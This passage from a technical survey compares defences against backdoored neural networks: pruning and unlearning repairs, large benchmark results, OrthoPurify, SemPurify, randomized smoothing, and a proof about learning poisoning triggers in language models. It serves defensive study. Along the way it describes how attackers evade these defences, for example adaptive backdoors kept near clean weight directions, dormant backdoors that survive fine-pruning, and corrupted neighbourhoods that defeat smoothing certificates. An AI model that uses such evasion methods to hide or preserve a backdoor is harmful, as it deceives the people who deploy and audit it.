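The method doesn't require knowing whether the model has a backdoor, but it assumes that any backdoor sits in filters ordinary images don't use. Dunnett and colleagues doubt that this holds in general, because measurements published with a later pruning method showed that most filters responded to the trigger to some degree. Further training can't be relied on to remove the backdoor either, because an attacker can build a network that gradient descent does not change, as described earlier.

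Other repairs are meant to make the network unlearn the backdoor. One method, SAU, searches for small changes to clean images that cause the original network and the partly repaired one to make the same mistake. It uses these changes in place of the unknown trigger and trains the network to ignore them.

All these repairs keep most of Eve's weights, whereas the global mitigator for Fourier-heavy functions takes only a list of terms from her model. Repairing two different suspect networks generally gives two different results, and there is no canonical model to compare them with.

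### What the large benchmarks found

Dunnett and colleagues tested 16 repairs against eight attacks in 122,236 experiments. They combined the attacks with three image datasets, four network designs and three poisoning rates (the proportion of training images that carry the trigger), which gave 288 attack scenarios. They tried the repairs with 2, 10 and 100 clean images per class, and repeated each setting ten times with different images. The study appeared in November 2024, so its rankings do not cover the newer methods described below.

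Most of the newer repairs did not clearly improve on the methods from 2018. No pruning method had better median results than fine-pruning. Among the methods that retrain the weights, only SAU and FT-SAM stopped attacks better than plain fine-tuning, and both reduced accuracy on clean images more. Many repairs had a low median attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's answer) but failed badly in some settings.

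A repaired network may also stop giving the attacker's label without giving the right one. For example, it may no longer classify a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit sign, but still misclassify it. Even the best two methods often failed to restore the right label. Local mitigation, by contrast, must return the canonical label for that same input.

Dunnett and colleagues point out that a defender cannot measure attack success after a repair, because the defender has no triggered inputs to test. The defender can measure only accuracy on clean images, which was already good before the repair. So even if a repair works in most settings, the defender cannot tell whether it worked in theirs. A defender who relies on the theorems cannot run the test either, but has a proof instead.

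*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) compares a wider range of defences, including some that work at run time. It reviews 183 papers and reports more than 3,000 experiments with five attacks. The table gives their average results for two repairs and two run-time defences on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The ranges cover poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%.

| Defence | Kind | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images |
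|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | repair | 21–33% | 62–65% |
| I-BAU | repair | 25–26% | 38–40% |
| Scale-Up | run time | 49–84% | 56–63% |
| BadExpert | run time | 67–99% | 80–82% |

Both repairs, I-BAU and NAD, stopped more attacks than either run-time defence, BadExpert or Scale-Up. BadExpert kept the most accuracy but let most attacks through, while NAD kept more accuracy than Scale-Up. I-BAU greatly reduced accuracy even on networks without a backdoor, which averaged about 40% accuracy after I-BAU and 82% with BadExpert. I-BAU therefore fails the handwashing test, which requires that a treatment not harm a clean model.

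On ImageNet-1K, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, only one defence worked. Metasift kept attack success at 1% or less, with an accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%, but it screens the training data before anyone trains a model, so a buyer who receives a finished model cannot use it. The other defences either left the backdoor working or ruined the network's accuracy. Abad and colleagues used each method's default settings and acknowledge that this probably understates what some of them can do. Still, 73% of the papers they reviewed had tested only on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two much easier datasets, and only 58% had considered an attacker who knows the defence.

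### A repair from 2026

A newer repair, OrthoPurify, does much better in its inventors' own tests. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, designed it for models that describe images or answer questions about them. Developers usually make such a model by fine-tuning a public one, so the defender can see exactly how the weights changed. The procedure is:

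1. subtract the public weights from the suspect model's weights, which leaves the suspect update;
2. fine-tune the public model for eight steps on 64 clean samples, which gives a rough clean update;
3. in each weight matrix, find the ten main directions of both updates and measure the angles between the two sets;
4. remove from the suspect update every direction that lies more than 50° away from the clean ones.

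The idea came from comparing backdoored updates with benign ones. Most of their main directions were within 30° of each other, but in each of six attacks one direction was more than 70° away, and removing it disabled the backdoor.

Yang and colleagues tested OrthoPurify against six attacks on two models, with one captioning task and one question-answering task. It reduced attack success from between 82% and 100% to 0% in all 24 combinations. Changes in the score on clean questions ranged from a gain of 3.6 points to a loss of 8.8. Plain fine-tuning was far less reliable. Against one attack, it reduced the success rate from 97% to 0.2%, but the score on clean questions fell from 84 to 9. OrthoPurify also did little harm to models without a backdoor, so a defender could apply it routinely.

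Yang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who trained the backdoor to stay close to the clean directions. The defender then had to lower the cutoff from 50° to 20° to bring attack success back to zero. When the attacker pushed the backdoor closer still, it stopped working even without the defense. The defender can't see whether an attack has adapted but can measure performance on clean inputs, so they recommend the lowest cutoff that preserves that performance. This is sensible advice, but their results cover only the adaptive attacks they tried.

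OrthoPurify also assumes that the public starting model is trustworthy. If Eve trained her network from scratch, there is no starting model to subtract, so the method doesn't apply. The theorems make no such assumption about how the suspect model was produced.

Dependence on clean data is another weakness of repairs in general. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) found that leading methods need high-quality clean data from the same distribution as the training data and are much less effective with data from other sources. Yang and colleagues report that OrthoPurify remained effective in tests with three mismatched sources.

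### Backdoors that may lie dormant

A low attack success rate does not prove that the backdoor is gone. Yang and colleagues measured the squared size of the suspect update along the hijacked directions before and after each repair. Four older repairs, including fine-pruning, left at least 93% of the original value, and some increased it. OrthoPurify left at most 17%.

In one of the captioning tests, fine-pruning cut attack success from 99.4% to 0.6%, yet the weight change that encoded the trigger was still largely there. This suggests that fine-pruning made the backdoor dormant instead of erasing it.

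The evidence is indirect. The measurement does not show that an attacker could reactivate the backdoor, and the hijacked directions had little effect when Yang and colleagues kept only that part of the update. But a buyer who plans to fine-tune a repaired model has reason to be careful, because nobody has shown that the remaining traces are harmless. Total variation security would remove this worry, because a cleaned model that is nearly indistinguishable from a canonical one cannot carry Eve's traces.

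### Cleaning each input

Defences at run time try to destroy the trigger before the input reaches the model. SemPurify, which Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026), in *SemPurify*, developed for images, works as follows:

1. a trusted image-tagging model lists what the picture shows, such as "clock", "church" and "tower", and records finer visual features;
2. a simple transformation such as blurring damages any trigger, along with other details;
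3. an image generator restores the details, guided by the tags and features;
4. the suspect model classifies the restored picture.

The defender needs neither the model's weights nor any clean samples, and does not have to know which pictures carry a trigger. Yu and colleagues tested it against five attacks on each of three datasets, with these average results:

| Dataset | Attack success, before and after | Accuracy on clean images, before and after | Accuracy on triggered images, before and after |
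|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9%, 1.2% | 89.4%, 86.3% | 10.1%, 85.0% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 99.8%, 2.4% | 98.1%, 90.8% | 5.9%, 85.8% |
| Imagenette | 89.9%, 3.2% | 86.2%, 83.7% | 18.8%, 82.6% |

Unlike many repairs, SemPurify usually restores the right label as well as blocking the wrong one. It reduces clean accuracy most on traffic signs, by as much as 16 points against an attack that slightly warps the image.

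This kind of cleaning handles one input at a time, but it does not protect a chosen input as local mitigation does, because it still runs the suspect model on something very similar to x*. If the trigger is a sticker or a faint pattern, the restored picture no longer contains it. But if Eve sells a face-recognition lock that opens for one particular stranger, the lock still opens for the restored photograph, because the method is meant to preserve what the picture shows, including the stranger's face.

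The tax office could likewise rewrite every address in a standard format before querying Eve's model. This would defeat a secret edit such as an abbreviated street name, but not a whitelist, because the people on the list submit ordinary filings. A local mitigator handles both cases because it never relies on the model's answers at or near x*.

### Cost per model and cost per input

In the calculations for parities and linear functions, cleaning the whole model took less work than local mitigation after roughly 1,000 to 1,400 inputs. With real networks, this can happen much sooner. Yang and colleagues compared OrthoPurify, which repairs the model itself, with two run-time defences for the same kind of model. OrthoPurify took less total computing time than one defence after 16 queries and less than the other after 68. The run-time defences were also less reliable. An attack that inserts a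 phrase into an otherwise normal caption still succeeded 50% of the time against one and 12% of the time against the other.

Repair times vary widely. *Patronus* (2025), a defence for pre-trained language models, takes about five and a half minutes for each pass over its training data, while Abad and colleagues stopped several defences that had not finished after ten hours. Only about 5% of the papers they reviewed reported running times.

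Yu and colleagues timed image-cleaning methods on one A100 graphics processor and found that they took between 0.005 and 15.3 seconds per picture. SemPurify took 0.51 seconds. *ODPure* (2026), which cleans inputs for models that locate objects in a picture, takes about 15 seconds. Slower methods did not reliably protect better. With the slowest method in Yu and colleagues' comparison, attacks on Imagenette still succeeded 34% of the time on average, against 3% with SemPurify.

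Cleaning 100 million pictures with SemPurify would take one such processor about 590 days, and the slowest method would take 48 years. Run-time cleaning therefore makes most sense for a user who has few inputs, or who can only query a model over the internet and so cannot repair its weights.

### Randomized smoothing and its certified radius

Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, is a run-time defence that does come with a proof. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. If p is the probability that a noisy copy of x gets the majority answer, then the vote gives the same answer at every point within a distance

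R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved this in 2019 for any model whatsoever.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which the model gives the majority answer everywhere on one side of a flat boundary and the other answer everywhere beyond it. If a noisy copy of x lands on the majority side with probability p, the boundary is σ·Φ⁻¹(p) away from x. When x moves to the boundary, the two answers become equally likely and the vote can change. By the theorem, x must move at least this far to change the vote under any other arrangement with the same p.

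The certified radius neutralises a trigger only if it is larger than the change the trigger makes to the input. This is a severe limit even for small triggers. In a colour image whose values run from 0 for black to 1 for full brightness, turning a block of 3 × 3 pixels from black to white changes 27 values by 1 each, a distance of √27, or about 5.2. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is only 1.16.

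Stronger noise increases the radius but also makes the picture harder to classify, which lowers p. The defender must also estimate p by sampling. With 1,000 noisy copies, even if all get the same answer, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p is above 0.993, which gives a radius of about 2.46σ. To cover the white block, σ would have to be at least 2.1, more than twice the range from black to white, which would leave very little of the picture to recognise.

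The more basic weakness, noted earlier, is that the attacker can corrupt an entire neighbourhood of x*. The certificate guarantees that the vote stays the same near x*, but not that it is correct. Suppose inputs have 100 features and are uniformly distributed over the unit ball, x* is the centre, and σ = 0.05. The noise is then typically about σ·√100 = 0.5 long. If Eve corrupts every input within 0.6 of the centre, more than 99% of the noisy copies fall inside the corrupted region. The vote then returns Eve's answer, and the formula certifies it to a radius of more than 0.11.

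This does not noticeably reduce the accuracy of Eve's model, because the corrupted region contains only 0.6¹⁰⁰ of all inputs, or about 6 × 10⁻²³. The local mitigators for linear functions and polynomials easily defeat the same backdoor, because each of their queries looks like a random input and so has only that probability of landing in the corrupted region.

Smoothing requires the target function to give nearby inputs the same label, which is roughly true for photographs. For self-correction, the labels of distant inputs must determine the label at x*. Polynomials have this property, but there is no obvious counterpart for photographs.

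### When the defender can learn the trigger

Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger would matter less if defenders could always work out the trigger. Kaneko's October 2026 preprint, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that one common kind of attacker cannot use cryptography to stop defenders from doing this. These attackers plant a backdoor only by labelling training examples, so the model must learn the rule that decides which inputs are triggers from those labels alone.

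The proof treats the attacker's training procedure as a learning algorithm for the trigger rule, since it takes examples, each marked as a trigger or not, and produces a model that reacts to new triggers but not to other inputs. A defender who holds as many marked examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and obtain a model that recognises triggers about as well as the attacker's does, even if the rule contains a secret key. It follows that an attacker cannot install a rule in this way if no efficient algorithm can learn it.

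Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the attacker chose one of two secret rules. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, a list was a trigger if the weighted sum of its numbers, using 16 secret weights and taken modulo 1,024, was at least 512. Attacker and defender trained on the same number of examples, including 10,000 triggers in the largest test.

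With the easy rule, the backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. With the hard rule, both were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised much of their training data but could not apply the rule to new lists. The two sides' models also performed about equally well on three published attacks, based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics.

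The result matters less than its title suggests for defences that work without detection, because the defender needs many inputs already labelled as triggers or non-triggers. Somebody who has a large collection of working triggers has in effect already detected the backdoor. Kaneko suggests that such examples might come from deliberate attempts to provoke misbehaviour or from investigating an incident, and describes oblivious defence as the natural response without them. The theorem also shows only how to reconstruct the trigger rule, not how to detect or remove a backdoor.

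In one set of tests, the defender did obtain the examples without help. The trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to appear in the text. An existing search method proposed likely triggers, and the defender labeled them based on how the backdoored model reacted. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the attacker's own labels. It needed more examples for three to eight strings and usually failed for ten.

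The theorem also does not restrict Eve, who sells the finished model. She can write a backdoor directly into the weights or tamper with the randomness of training, as the constructions of undetectable backdoors do. A company that trained its own model on data from the internet may be able to reconstruct a poisoner's trigger after an incident and filter inputs that match it. A company that bought its model from Eve cannot count on doing this, so it still needs a defence that works without finding the backdoor or its trigger.

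### Self-correction and language

None of the defences in the two benchmarks uses self-correction, and neither do OrthoPurify and SemPurify. The obstacle is the target function, because correcting a network's answer about one photograph would require computing the correct answer from the network's answers about other, unrelated photographs.

For text, this becomes the open question, raised in Alam and Saalmann's lecture notes, of whether natural language is randomly self-reducible. Some questions that people put to language models certainly are. Suppose a user wants the product of a and b modulo 1,009 from a model that may have a backdoor. The user draws random numbers r and s, and asks for four products in separate conversations:

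- (a − r) × (b − s)
- (a − r) × s
- r × (b − s)
- r × s

The four answers add up to a × b modulo 1,009, and each question on its own is a random multiplication. If the model is wrong on at most 5% of random multiplications, a trial of four questions fails at most 20% of the time, and a majority vote over several trials makes a wrong answer less likely. The user must phrase every question the same way so that the wording cannot carry a trigger.

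It is much harder to see how self-correction would work for a question about meaning. A user could reword the question ten ways and take a vote, but this resembles randomized smoothing more than self-correction, because all ten versions are about the same thing. If Eve's model answers every question about a certain company falsely, all ten answers about that company will be false, and so will the result of the vote.

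To correct an answer about whether a particular contract is enforceable, the user would have to ask about several other contracts. Each would have to look like an ordinary contract unrelated to the original, but the combined answers would have to settle the original question. This is possible in arithmetic because numbers can be split into random parts and added up again. It is unknown whether anything similar is possible for contracts, or for most of what people ask language models. The lecture notes also leave open whether smoothing and self-correction could be combined, which might suit tasks that have some of both kinds of structure.
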